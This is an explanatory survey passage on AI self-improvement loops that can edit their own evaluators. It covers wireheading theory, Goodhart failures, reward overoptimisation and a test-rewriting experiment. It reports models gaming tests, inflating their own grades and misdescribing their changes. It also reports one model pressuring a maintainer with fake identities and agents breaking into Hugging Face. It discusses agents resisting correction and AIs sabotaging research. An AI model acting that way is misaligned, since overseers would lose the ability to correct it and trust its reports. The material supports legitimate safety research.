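where L is human labour and α is the share of tasks that AI can do. With half the tasks automated, the limit is 4 times what people could do alone. At 90% it is 100 times, and at 99% it is 10,000 times. If judging results were among the last tasks left to people, automating it would bring a very large gain in speed. It would also remove a check that doesn't depend on the system, so the same decision could be critical in both senses. Keeping people in charge of evaluation would cost the most speed just when AI could do nearly everything else.

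### Harm under an evaluator the system never edits

The third rival view challenges the critical-step argument on safety grounds. To do great harm, a system needs enough capability, access to something important, and either a harmful goal or a user who has one. It can have all of these while people keep full control of its evaluation. For example, a model that has learned to break into computers under a fixed, accurate evaluator can already break into a hospital's network.

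Bot Mutiny summarises a case that Anthropic disclosed. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 invented fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. The model did not need access to its own evaluator to do this. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

Rapid AI progress can also be dangerous without an intelligence explosion. Davidson expects that fully automating AI research would make progress two to three times as fast even if it never accelerated further, and he thinks society could not cope with that pace. People would have less time to test each model before the next one arrived, even if every test remained sound.

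Faster progress doesn't always mean immediate danger. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July 2026 models were low, even though it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. A threshold based on the speed of research can give useful warning, but people still need separate evidence about what a model would do and what it can access.

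The reply about evaluation helps only partly here. A better evaluator might reveal a dangerous ability before anyone deploys the model, so the quality of evaluation is critical for safety whether or not the system can edit its evaluator. Evaluation can also lead a system to cause harm. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, apparently to learn how a test was scored. But neither point shows that a system must edit its evaluator before it can cause a disaster.

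How much worse the editing makes things depends largely on how quickly the harm happens. If insecure code spreads through software over several years, people can trace and repair the fault using a standard that the system can't change, and without that standard the damage could become permanent. If an agent disables a power grid in an afternoon, such a standard won't restore power, though it may help investigators later.

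## Would an optimiser choose to change its own evaluation?

A system that can edit its evaluator may still have reasons not to. Theorists have mostly studied this question using agents with a utility function, a rule inside the agent that assigns a number to every possible outcome. The evaluator in a self-improvement loop is different because it scores the agent from outside. The two are equivalent only if the agent's goal is to get a high score.

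### Why an agent might protect its goals

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro expects self-improving systems to protect their goals because a successor with other goals would serve the present ones badly. His *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference talk on the paper, gives the example of an agent that loves books and meets an arsonist who suggests burning them. Suppose the agent expects to save 1,000 books a year if it keeps its goal and to destroy 1,000 a year if it adopts the arsonist's. Its successor would be content with the fires, but the agent refuses because it judges the change by its present goal.

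The talk allows for some exceptions. An agent might have the peculiar goal of containing a certain utility function, which it could achieve only by rewriting itself. Another might delete part of its utility function that took up a lot of memory, if it never expected to need that part. More plausibly, an agent might give itself a desire for revenge and show this to its rivals to deter them from attacking.

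Whether an agent would wirehead depends on what its utility function refers to. A chess program might keep a count of its wins in memory. If its goal is to maximise that number, it can stop playing and increase the number directly, but if its goal is to win games, changing the number achieves nothing. Two programs with these different goals could play identically until they gained access to their own memory.

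### Three ways to value the future

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned Omohundro's argument into mathematics. In their model, the agent takes an ordinary action at each step and also picks the utility function it will use from the next step on. It can make any modification at any time, which overstates what real systems can do. Whether it changes its utility function depends on how it calculates the value of the future:

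- Hedonistic agent: E_same[Σ γ^(k−t) uₖ₊₁(hₖ)]
- Ignorant agent: E_same[Σ γ^(k−t) uₜ(hₖ)]
- Realistic agent: E_real[Σ γ^(k−t) uₜ(hₖ)]

Each sum runs over all steps k from the present step t onwards. The history hₖ is everything that has happened up to step k, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. The hedonistic agent judges each step by uₖ₊₁, the utility function it will have by then, while the other two judge every step by their present function, uₜ. E_same is the average over futures in which the agent keeps following its present policy, its rule for choosing actions. E_real is the average over futures in which each modified successor chooses its own actions.

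Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug lets it submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose it plays one game per step, each win is worth 1, and γ is 0.9. Suppose also that it wins 60% of its games with its original utility function and 10% after replacing it.

| Agent | Value of keeping its goal | Value of switching | Choice |
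|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Switches |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Could do either |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 | Keeps its goal |

All three agents value keeping the goal at 0.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 6. The hedonistic agent values switching at 10, because it expects its new utility function to award 1 at every step. The ignorant agent still counts wins, but it assumes its present self will go on choosing the moves, so switching seems to make no difference. It could therefore switch by accident or for a trivial benefit. For example, if switching raised its chance of winning the first game to 61%, it would value the switch at 6.01 and accept. The realistic agent foresees that it would play the first game properly and then lose interest, so it values switching at 0.6 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5.

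Everitt and colleagues warn that designers who overlook self-modification are likely to build a hedonistic or an ignorant agent. A self-improvement loop can make the hedonistic agent's mistake even if no part of the loop has goals. If the gate accepts a new evaluator whenever scores rise under that evaluator, one that gives everything full marks would pass immediately. The Red Queen Gödel Machine avoids this by testing every proposed evaluator on a fixed anchor, which plays the same role as the realistic agent's current utility function.

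### What the theorem guarantees

Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, its self-modifications are safe by its original utility function. In every situation the agent actually reaches, its current policy does as well by that function as the first policy would have done.

The proof works one step at a time. Suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and is considering a successor that would act worse after some possible observation. The agent gives every observation at least a small probability, so this successor has a strictly lower expected value than the original policy. An optimal agent therefore never picks it, and the same reasoning applies at the next step. The agent can still make useful changes, such as rewriting its code to run faster.

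"Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents" (Everitt et al., 2016) concludes that the ability to self-modify is harmless to an agent's original goal if and only if the agent foresees the consequences and judges them by its current utility function. But if the designers made a mistake in that goal, the agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If they wanted it to learn its goal gradually from people, it may modify itself to stop learning. It may also stop exploring, because exploration usually lowers the utility it expects.

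Such an agent could protect its utility function and still tamper with the evaluator outside it. For example, an agent might value fast code while the loop's evaluator also tests for security. The loop would eventually replace this agent with a slower but more secure successor. The agent can prevent that by weakening the security tests, and the theorem gives it no reason not to. So an agent's protection of its goals keeps the evaluator safe only if those goals already agree with the evaluator.

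### Agents that control their own inputs

The theorem also does not cover changes to the information that the utility function receives. Everitt and colleagues note that the realistic chess agent would refuse to rewrite its goal but might alter the chess program to report high reward without any wins. Because its utility function depends on the reported reward, the agent would not count this as a failure.

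In their 2011 paper *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau study this possibility with an imaginary device called the delusion box. It sits between the world and the agent's senses, and the agent can program it to replace any observation with another. They consider four kinds of ideal agent.

| Agent | What it values | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | A high reward signal | Sets the signal to its maximum |
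| Goal-seeking | Observations that show it has reached its goal | Produces those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | Predicting its next observation correctly | Makes its observations predictable |
| Knowledge-seeking | Observations that rule out theories about the world | Avoids regular use, because it learns little from observations it wrote itself |

The reinforcement-learning agent can start using the box before it is certain that the box exists. It starts, at the latest, when the probability it assigns to the box existing exceeds 1 / (2 − r), where r is the average reward it expects to earn without the box. An agent that expects 0.6 out of 1 starts by the time it is 71% sure, and one that expects 0.9 starts by the time it is 91% sure. The formula assumes that if there is no box, trying to use it earns nothing and honest work earns full reward. Real conditions would usually favour the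 attempt more, so an agent might start sooner.

The goal-seeking agent shows a limit of Omohundro's answer to wireheading. A designer can give an agent a goal instead of a reward, but if the agent recognises success only by its observations, it can still fake those observations. Ring and Orseau point out that even Schmidhuber's proof-based Gödel Machine could use the box, because a proof that the box raises expected reward would be valid.

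Ring and Orseau then let the world change the agent's code as well. In a simple case, the reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive, because it gets full reward as long as its code stays intact. This is one reason to doubt that a wireheading system would be harmless. Most of their results are informal arguments about idealised agents that no computer could run, so they identify incentives but don't predict how soon a real system would act on them.

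### People as part of the evaluator

If people supply the ratings, an agent can also corrupt its evaluation by changing the people. *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* (Hibbard, 2015) proposes a utility function meant to remove the incentive to do so. The agent uses its model of the world to simulate how people would rate an outcome, instead of reading a reward from its inputs.

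The designer then has to decide which version of people's values to use for the rating. If the agent always uses their latest values, it gains by making people easier to please. If it instead judges its plans by their values on a fixed date, and its program moves that date forward from time to time, it may disable these updates because they threaten its present goal. This is another form of the realistic agent's resistance to learning new goals.

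Hibbard's solution uses people's values from just before each action, but gives the action a value of 0 if it raised the ratings by changing the raters. The test compares ratings of the same events by people as they were before the action and as they are later. Suppose people would have rated a year with an AI companion at 0.5 beforehand, but rate that same year at 0.8 once the companion has influenced them. The 0.3 increase comes from the change in the people, so the companion's action gets a value of 0. The strictest version of the rule allows no such increase at any later time, while a looser one requires only that the average increase be zero or less.

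But people also change their values for good reasons. A tutor who taught someone to enjoy mathematics would fail the same test. The rule also applies to past actions, so its protection depends on how well the agent generalises from them to new ones. Hibbard finds it hard to imagine a proof that the rule would prevent future corruption and suggests estimating the probability instead.

### Small errors in choosing a successor

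The realistic agent's guarantee requires it to make the best available choice every time. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, examine agents that fall slightly short. They call an agent an ε-optimiser if the total discounted utility it can expect is at most ε below the best possible. If such an agent can modify itself, then by step t its expected loss can be as large as

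ε / γ^(t−1)

up to the most that any agent could earn, which is 1 / (1 − γ).

The loss can grow this much because the agent discounts the future. At the first step, a loss that will occur at step t counts for only γ^(t−1) times its full size, so an agent that tolerates a tiny error today may accept a huge one later. If γ is 0.9 and ε is 0.01, the possible loss grows about tenfold every 22 steps and reaches the maximum of 10 after 66. The agent could adopt a successor that works perfectly for 66 steps and then never does anything useful again, because the loss, discounted to the first step, is slightly less than 0.01. An ε-optimiser that can't modify itself stays within 0.01 of the best at every step.

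An agent that really cares so little about the future has lost almost nothing by its own standard. The result matters when designers used discounting only to keep the calculation manageable but still want the system to work at step 67.

Tětek and colleagues find that other imperfections don't get worse in this way. In the table, the maximum is 10 except in the last row, where it is 100.

| Imperfection | Example | Limit on the loss |
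|---|---|---|
| Slightly suboptimal choices | ε = 0.01 | 0.01 at first, 10 after 66 steps |
| Slightly wrong utility function | Off by up to 0.01 per step | 0.2 at any time |
| Slightly wrong beliefs | Probabilities off by up to 0.01 | 1.65 at any time |
| Too much discounting | γ is 0.9 but should be 0.99 | About 87 at any time |

An agent with a slightly wrong utility function still chooses its successors perfectly by that function, so it passes on an error of the same size. A constant limit can still be large. For example, the impatient agent in the last row would choose seven good steps and then nothing over seven empty steps and then success forever.

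In this model, slight carelessness in picking successors can do more harm over time than a small mistake in the goal. That is worrying for self-improvement loops, which pick successors based on a limited number of tests. But Tětek and colleagues analyse the worst case, in which the agent can modify itself without limit and nobody can correct it.

### Would an AI decline to improve itself?

Goal protection may also be a reason for an AI not to improve itself at all. Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that a more capable AI threatens the AI that builds it for the same reasons that it threatens people. For example, if an AI that makes paper clips builds a stronger AI to collect steel, the new AI may take apart the first one's hardware for the metal. If the first AI instead gives the new one a copy of its own goal, and that goal is to maximise the clips that the AI itself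 makes, the two will compete.

Giving both AIs the same scoring function doesn't solve the problem, because training can instil goals that merely correlated with a high score. An AI trained to make paper clips may have come to value bending metal. Its successor may discover that casting is more efficient and come to value casting. The successor makes more clips, but the first AI would consider the metal wasted.

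According to Salib, the outcome depends on the order in which AI acquires the abilities to improve itself, to recognise this danger, and to align a successor with its own goals. Salib considers all six possible orders and concludes that recognising the danger will probably come first and alignment last. Most people can follow the argument that advanced AI is risky, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. Salib therefore predicts that progress will plateau around human level, at least if AIs get what they want. They might even cooperate to prevent improvement, since there would be few of them at first and they could show one another their code, and they might also sabotage human research.

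The argument is weakest for improvements that leave an AI's goals alone, such as moving to faster chips, using better tools, or running short-lived copies. Salib answers that copies may compete with the original and that a large increase in speed could change an AI's priorities. These risks are real but seem smaller than the risk of training a new system. An AI could also use the safer improvements to get better at judging the riskier ones.

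An optimiser might make changes gradually, test each one and keep a backup. But a successor whose goals had changed would have no reason to restore the backup, so something the successor couldn't influence would have to decide whether to restore it. An AI trying to improve itself safely would therefore need the same kind of independent standard that its human designers need.

Refusing to improve may not protect an AI's goals either. Salib notes that people are likely to stop running old models once they have better ones. Suppose an AI expects people to replace it within a year and thinks their next model has a 5% chance of sharing its goals. If it could build a successor with a 30% chance of sharing them, doing so would give it a better chance of preserving its goals, even though the successor probably wouldn't share them.

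So far there has been no plateau, and Anthropic's models have been improving faster than before. But this is a poor test of Salib's prediction, because people decide to build each new model, and self-improvement loops don't require the agent's consent either.

### Language models that set their own reward

Cohen and colleagues' argument about wireheading applies only to agents that plan far ahead. But even a short-sighted agent should prefer tampering if it is free and certain to work. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* proves this for rewards between 0 and 1. The proof assumes that a tampering action is always available and always earns a reward of 1, while honest work earns at most r on average, with r below 1.

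An agent that tampers at every step earns 1 / (1 − γ) in total. An agent that works honestly for one step and tampers from then on earns at most r + γ / (1 − γ), which is lower by at least 1 − r. If honest work earns no more than 0.8 per step, tampering from the start earns at least 0.2 more, however little the agent cares about the future.

The paper then tests this on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, two small language models. Each learned to classify film reviews as positive or negative, do single-digit arithmetic, and summarise news articles in one sentence. An automatic measure of word overlap with a reference summary scored the summaries. Training lasted 500 rounds and took one of three forms:

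- In the control condition, the reward was the true score.
- In the honest condition, the model also graded its own answer, but the reward was still the true score.
- In the self-grade condition, the model's grade was the reward.

The honest and self-grade conditions used the same prompts, so any difference between them comes from the link between grade and reward.

In the self-grade condition, rewards quickly rose to about 0.95. On summaries, Llama's true score stayed around 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control condition. The model was learning to grade itself generously instead of learning to summarise. Grades exceeded true scores by an average of about 0.92 for summaries, but only about 0.20 for film reviews. The researchers suggest that honest work looks less promising on ambiguous tasks, which makes a guaranteed high grade more attractive.

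Separating grades from rewards removed the incentive to inflate them, but it didn't make the grades accurate. In the honest condition, where a high grade earned nothing, the models still overrated their summaries by about 0.55, though their overconfidence on reviews and arithmetic was close to zero or negative. So about 0.37 of the 0.92 gap on summaries came from letting the grade set the reward, and the rest was ordinary overconfidence.

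A model can also inflate its grades without abandoning its task. Mistral kept an accuracy of about 0.75 on arithmetic while it graded itself too highly, which is harder to notice than a collapse in accuracy. The experiment is limited, though, because the models were small, the training was short, and the researchers gave the models control of the reward from the start. The researchers warn that a more capable model might inflate its grades even when they don't affect its reward, for example to influence whether people deploy it.

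### Do trained models resemble these agents?

The self-grading models behaved like hedonistic agents, but that behaviour doesn't require hedonistic reasoning, or even a concept of reward. The training method makes an answer more likely if it earned more reward than usual. When a model happened to give itself a high grade, it got a high reward, so training made it give high grades more often.

The forum post *When is reward ever the optimization target* takes up an argument by the AI researcher Alex Turner that reward is not, in general, what a trained agent tries to get. In Turner's view, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. If people press a reward button when a robot puts trash in a bin, the robot was probably computing something about trash and bins at the time, so training makes it better at dealing with trash but doesn't automatically make it care about the button.

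If the robot later finds out about the button, it may foresee that pressing the button would make it care about buttons and leave the trash on the floor. If it cares about trash, it won't press the button. On this account, training could produce something like the realistic agent, whose goals come from what it did to earn reward. Those goals might still differ from the ones its designers intended.

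Turner's argument was about training methods that adjust behaviour directly, without planning ahead. *When is reward ever the optimization target* cites the writer Gwern's objection that reward is in fact the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. The objection is most persuasive for systems that search for the action with the highest predicted reward, because their design resembles that of Ring and Orseau's reinforcement-learning agent.

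Language models are a harder case because their pretraining data includes a lot of text about reward, so reinforcement learning can strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. Turner now accepts this and considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, but he still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce it spontaneously.

A trained model may not protect its goals as firmly as the realistic agent does. *AI prediction case study 5*, an assessment of Omohundro's thesis, treats people as possible counterexamples. People don't maximise expected utility, and they rarely try to become more rational. If an AI can have any motivation a person can have, it need not have Omohundro's drives. People also make choices they know will change their values, such as having children.

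An experiment could separate some of these possibilities by letting a model choose between finishing a task without getting the reward and getting the reward without finishing the task. A model that reliably chose the reward would count as a reward optimiser in Turner's sense. Most cheating on tests doesn't show whether a model is one, because an agent that writes known answers into its code might want the reward, want to appear successful, or just be repeating a habit that training strengthened.

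A self-improvement loop can run into trouble whether or not its agent would choose to change its own evaluation. The Darwin Gödel Machine agent that stopped writing its log markers only had to come upon an edit that the evaluator scored highly, whether or not it wanted a perfect score. An agent without stable goals may have no motive to tamper, but it also lacks the motive that would lead a realistic agent to refuse.

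## How proxy failure changes when the evaluator can be edited

A proxy can mislead a self-improvement loop even if the evaluator is fixed, but people can then often measure the failure and partly correct for it. Editing the evaluator can make this impossible. How much harm that does depends on why the proxy is failing.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimisation breaks the link between a proxy and a goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

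A database can illustrate all four. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, including building a database. The agents could run visible tests that checked one feature at a time, such as joining two tables or grouping results. Hidden tests combined those features in a single query, as real users would. Suppose a self-improvement loop keeps whichever version of an agent scores highest on the visible tests. That score is the proxy, and the true objective is a database that works in ordinary use.

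In the regressional form, the score is true quality plus random error, so the version with the highest score has probably also been lucky. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to choosing basketball players by height alone. Suppose quality and error are both normally distributed across versions, with standard deviations of 10 and 5 points. Real quality then accounts for 100 / (100 + 25), or 80%, of any lead over the average score. A version that scores 20 points above average is about 16 points better than average, and anyone who knows the two variances can make this correction.

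An edit can change the size of the evaluator's error. If the agent keeps only a random tenth of the tests, the error variance rises from 25 to about 250, and the same 20-point lead in score implies an expected true lead of about 6 points. Scores also spread out more, so the best score in each round would usually be higher even if no version had improved.

The distribution of the evaluator's errors also matters. According to *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), normally distributed errors produce only a weak effect. But if very large errors are common enough compared with very large differences in quality, higher scores go with lower quality among the top scorers. An edit to the evaluator could cause this by introducing a bug that makes a speed test occasionally record a running time of almost zero.

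The extremal form of proxy failure appears when optimisation pushes the system outside the range in which people observed the link between proxy and goal. Among mediocre databases, passing more feature tests probably means handling real queries better. Zhao and colleagues found that strong agents could pass nearly all the visible tests, and that the link then became unreliable. Among the worst tenth of runs, the gap between visible and hidden scores grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size, though program size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

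With a fixed evaluator, people can respond to proxy failure by adding tests that combine features. An agent that edits its evaluator might propose similar tests, and they might be better. But nobody has yet observed how scores on the new tests relate to quality, so people have to establish that relationship again after each edit.

In the causal form, an intervention breaks the link between the proxy and the goal. Suppose careful design used to raise both the test score and the quality of the database. If the loop then makes the agent patch failing tests one at a time, the score rises without better design and becomes a poorer guide to quality. Write access to the evaluator allows a more direct intervention, which Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation. Their example is a teacher who changes students' grades. If the teacher changes only some of them, the grades still carry some information,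 which makes the change harder to notice.

The adversarial form of proxy failure requires an agent whose goals differ from those of the people using the score. In SpecBench, an agent that was supposed to write a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run, instead produced 2,900 lines that looked up stored answers to the visible tests. New inputs expose this trick immediately if someone other than the agent chooses them. An agent that edits the evaluator could avoid exposure by adding only inputs whose answers it has already stored.

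The same edit can belong to either of the last two forms. An agent that deletes a difficult test may think the test is faulty, or it may want a higher score. The effect on the score is the same, but an agent that wants a higher score is likely to look for another way to get one if people restore the test.

### The overoptimisation curve

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how a fixed proxy fails as optimisation gets stronger. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used the scores of one large reward model, called gold rewards, as the ground truth. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, then optimised a language model against these proxies. The gold reward rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

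They measured optimisation by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far the model's answers have moved from those of the original model. The gain in gold reward, R, followed a different formula for each of two methods:

- Generating n answers and keeping the one the proxy scores highest: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β how fast the proxy loses its value. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2. With the first method, the gain peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. Choosing from 60,000 answers reduces the gain to about 1.16. Gao and colleagues found the first formula using up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

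In "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization", Gao et al. attributed α partly to regressional effects and β mainly to extremal ones. Normally distributed noise alone can slow the gain but can't reverse it. They didn't expect adversarial effects, because their GPT-3 models were too weak to manipulate the proxy. They warned that the formulas might fail for more capable systems.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the second formula also fits training methods that don't use a separate reward model, so the curve persists without an explicit proxy.

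More recent work links the curve to the amount of outside data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that in a simplified model the true gain can't exceed

σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of true quality, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. With σ at 1, p at 0.01 and 300,000 comparisons, the data limit the gain to about 4.2, however hard the system optimises. With a hundred times as many comparisons, the limit is still only about 5.2.

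Aouad and colleagues tested this with up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The best gain grew roughly with the square root of log M, as predicted, although log M fitted the results for the smallest proxies about as well. In the theorem, the labels depend on the true reward, so labels that a system generated from its own judgments would not raise the limit, however many it added.

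### When the scale moves

Gao and colleagues could draw their curve because the gold model never changed. Even so, because only differences between a reward model's scores are meaningful, they had to shift each model's scores so that the original language model averaged zero before they could compare the proxies.

In a loop that edits its evaluator, the scale can change from round to round. Suppose that version 1 scores 70 on evaluator A, and version 2 scores 75 on its replacement, evaluator B. If version 1 would score 80 on B, the change has two parts:

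75 − 70 = (75 − 80) + (80 − 70) = −5 + 10

The system got worse by 5 points on B's scale, but switching to that scale added 10, so a chart of current scores would show only a rise of 5. To separate the two effects, someone has to keep version 1 and score it with B. The measured 5-point drop is still only as reliable as B.

Replacing the evaluator can also help. Gao and colleagues considered collecting fresh human ratings and training a new reward model k times during a run. Under their assumptions, the final gain from reinforcement learning rises by βd log k, so four rounds add about 1.4βd. They didn't test this, and the benefit can't keep growing indefinitely with k. It also depends on the fresh ratings. The current score could rise by the same amount whether the new reward model had learned from those ratings or just gave higher scores.

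### Six tasks and three bad updates

An improvement loop can lose ability even if its evaluator is fixed and reports its measurements accurately. Moser and colleagues prove this with much simpler programs than those in their impossibility theorems, which involve programs that refer to the gate. In their Proposition 2, the loop measures how many tasks a program solves within a time limit, but people care about how many it solves eventually.

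Suppose a program has six tasks and a one-minute limit on each. The original version solves all six but runs slightly over the limit every time. Each update then brings one late answer under the limit and makes another late answer wrong.

| Version | Correct in time | Correct but late | Wrong | Bounded score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| First update | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
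| Second update | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Third update | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The gate applies its standard correctly, accepting each update because the bounded score rises. Nobody edits the evaluator, and nothing in the loop tries to deceive it. After the third update, the bounded score equals the true score, so someone who examined only the final version would find no gap between them.

Running all four versions with a longer time limit reveals the loss. Moser and colleagues therefore recommend keeping a short limit for everyday rounds and occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer one. They leave open how fast a system could drift if it adapted to the schedule of these checks.

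A hypothetical fourth update, which is not part of their proof, shows what evaluator editing would add. The system leaves its program unchanged and proposes removing tasks 4, 5 and 6 from the evaluator. The proposal looks sensible because no version has ever solved those tasks within a minute. Removing them would give the current program a perfect score, since it solves tasks 1, 2 and 3.

| Evaluation | Original | First update | Second update | Third update |
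|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six tasks, one minute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Six tasks, longer limit | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Three tasks, one minute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Three tasks, longer limit | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The edit hides the lost ability, though it didn't cause it. With the longer limit, the original evaluator showed a decline from 6 to 3, but the edited one gives every version full marks. An engineer could keep every old version, run the recommended check, and still find nothing wrong. To see the loss, the engineer would need the three tasks that the system removed.

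### A model that rewards its own mistakes

The evaluator can change without anyone proposing an edit. For example, training a self-rewarding model also changes how it judges outputs. Because the model and its judge share weights, they tend to make the same mistakes, and training can reinforce those mistakes even without an adversary. Chen and colleagues call this a self-confirming loop.

*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simple version in which a model answers a question several times and rewards whichever answer is most common. Suppose the correct answer is 15, and in ten attempts the model answers 12 seven times, 15 twice and 9 once. Each answer of 12 receives a reward of 1, and the two correct answers receive 0. Only the answer of 9 is correctly given 0, so nine of the ten rewards are wrong.

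Training on these rewards makes 12 more common. If the model eventually answers 12 every time, all ten rewards are wrong, and the model looks completely confident. If 12 had been correct, the same vote would have made every reward correct and led to the same unanimous answer. The level of agreement therefore can't show whether the model has learned the answer or been trained into a mistake.

A softer rule could reward each answer in proportion to how often it appears. In the example, this reduces the average error in the rewards from 0.9 to 0.66, but the answer 12 still earns the highest reward.

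To separate the causes of the problem, Tan and colleagues trained a small model on arithmetic and corrupted the correct rewards in different ways. For the same total error, rewarding wrong answers did more harm than failing to reward right ones. Linking the rewards more closely to the model's own opinion strengthened learning when its most common answer was right, but reinforced the mistake when that answer was wrong. Using a model as a judge instead of counting votes weakened this link overall, but the link could remain strong for incorrect answers, where it does the most damage.

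One remedy is to combine the verdicts of several different models. This performed 6.2% better than the best self-rewarding method tested and came within 3.6% of training on verified answers. The gain presumably depends on the models making different mistakes, so it may be smaller for errors they all learned from similar data.

### A question no longer worth answering

Suppose the company that ordered the database has since moved all its data to another product. The agent keeps making the database faster, and every visible and hidden test passes. None of the tests is wrong, but the work is no longer useful.

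This is the frame lock-in that Chen and colleagues describe. Other failures show up in quantities the loop already tracks, such as a shrinking variety of answers, but frame lock-in may not. Their evidence for it is scattered. In one simulated-physics study, agents reached the correct answer while defending an explanation that their own data contradicted. In another study, records of earlier failures sped up open-ended work but could discourage a capable agent from trying a new approach.

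Letting the agent edit the evaluator might solve this problem, which a fixed evaluator can't. The agent could propose replacing the speed tests with tests for moving data into the new product. But an agent could also make much the same proposal to avoid difficult tests. To tell these cases apart, people need information from outside the loop, such as what the company's staff now use.

Language models may not judge such proposals well on their own. Chen and colleagues report that twelve leading models were too optimistic about the soundness of 1,099 research proposals. Noticing that a whole line of work has lost its purpose is probably harder than judging a proposal that is already written.

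### Signs that a proxy is failing

The most direct warning is a self-score that rises while an outside score stalls or falls. Changes in the gap between the two scores are usually more informative than its size, because the outside test may just be harder. Zhao and colleagues addressed this by writing a reference program for each task that passed both the visible and the hidden tests. A gap therefore shows that the agent's program falls short of the specification, but it doesn't show that the agent cheated, because a database whose features work separately but not together can produce the same gap as a table of stored answers.

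More computing time doesn't reliably remove the gap. Zhao and colleagues tested the coding agent Claude Code with three methods of searching for better programs and found gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points, even though the visible scores were almost identical. More capable models had smaller gaps, but even the strongest had one.

Self-reports that never contain bad news are also suspicious. In a preliminary experiment in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026), an agent described all 54 of its changes as improvements, although 56% brought no measured gain or made things worse. The absence of alarms can also mislead. In *Blind to What They Can Fix* (Cao, Deng and Kersting, 2026), agents wrote checks to report failures in their own programs. After conditions changed, the checks missed at least half of the resulting failures in four of five domains. The strongest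 agent's checks caught most failures once it knew that nothing else would call it back to make repairs.

Changes to the tests can provide an earlier warning. Guo and colleagues list several ways an agent can make its own evaluation easier, including choosing simpler cases, lowering the pass mark, and measuring only situations unlike those in which people will use the system. A test suite can become easier even as it grows. If a version passes 50 of 100 difficult tests and the agent adds 200 easy ones that it also passes, its score rises from 50% to 83%. Running an old, unchanged version on the new tests is more informative than counting them. If its score jumps too, the tests have become easier for it.

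A loop can also get better at its tasks without getting better at improving itself. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) points out that an agent's benchmark score can diverge from the performance of the agents it produces. A fair test would give an old and a new improver the same starting agent and compare the results. In the Darwin Gödel Machine comparison, each run built its own archive, so the full run's eleven-point advantage doesn't show that a later agent would have made better changes to the same code.

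If the loop has overwritten the old evaluator or discarded the old versions, nobody can compare scores from before and after the evaluator changed. Gaps in those records are therefore a reason to distrust every later score.

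## What happened when AI agents could edit their own tests

In most of the systems described so far, people kept at least one test out of the agent's reach. In experiments from July 2026, Guo and colleagues studied agents with no such test by having language models repeatedly rewrite both a program that plays an Atari game and that program's tests.

### Ten rounds of rewriting a program and its tests

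The language model wrote code that chose the moves in the game. Its weights stayed the same, so any improvement had to come from the code. Each run started with a weak program and an initial set of tests, and lasted ten rounds. In each round, the model read the current code and test results, then submitted new versions of the program and the tests.

The tests returned a self-score between 0 and 1, usually the share of tests the program passed. Guo and colleagues measured how well the final program actually played by running it for 30 complete games. The model had no access to these results. These games also differed slightly from the ones it could practise on. For example, the game sometimes repeated the previous move.

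| Player | Breakout | Self-score on Breakout | Space Invaders | Ms. Pac-Man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 30.5 | | 1,668.7 | 6,951.6 |
| Random moves | 1.7 | | 148.0 | 307.3 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 | 1.00 | 270.0 | 550.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 | 0.94 | 310.0 | 203.7 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 | 0.91 | 282.3 | 1,572.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 | 1.00 | 271.8 | 879.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 | 0.77 | 136.8 | 364.4 |
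| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 | 1.00 | 69.8 | 345.3 |
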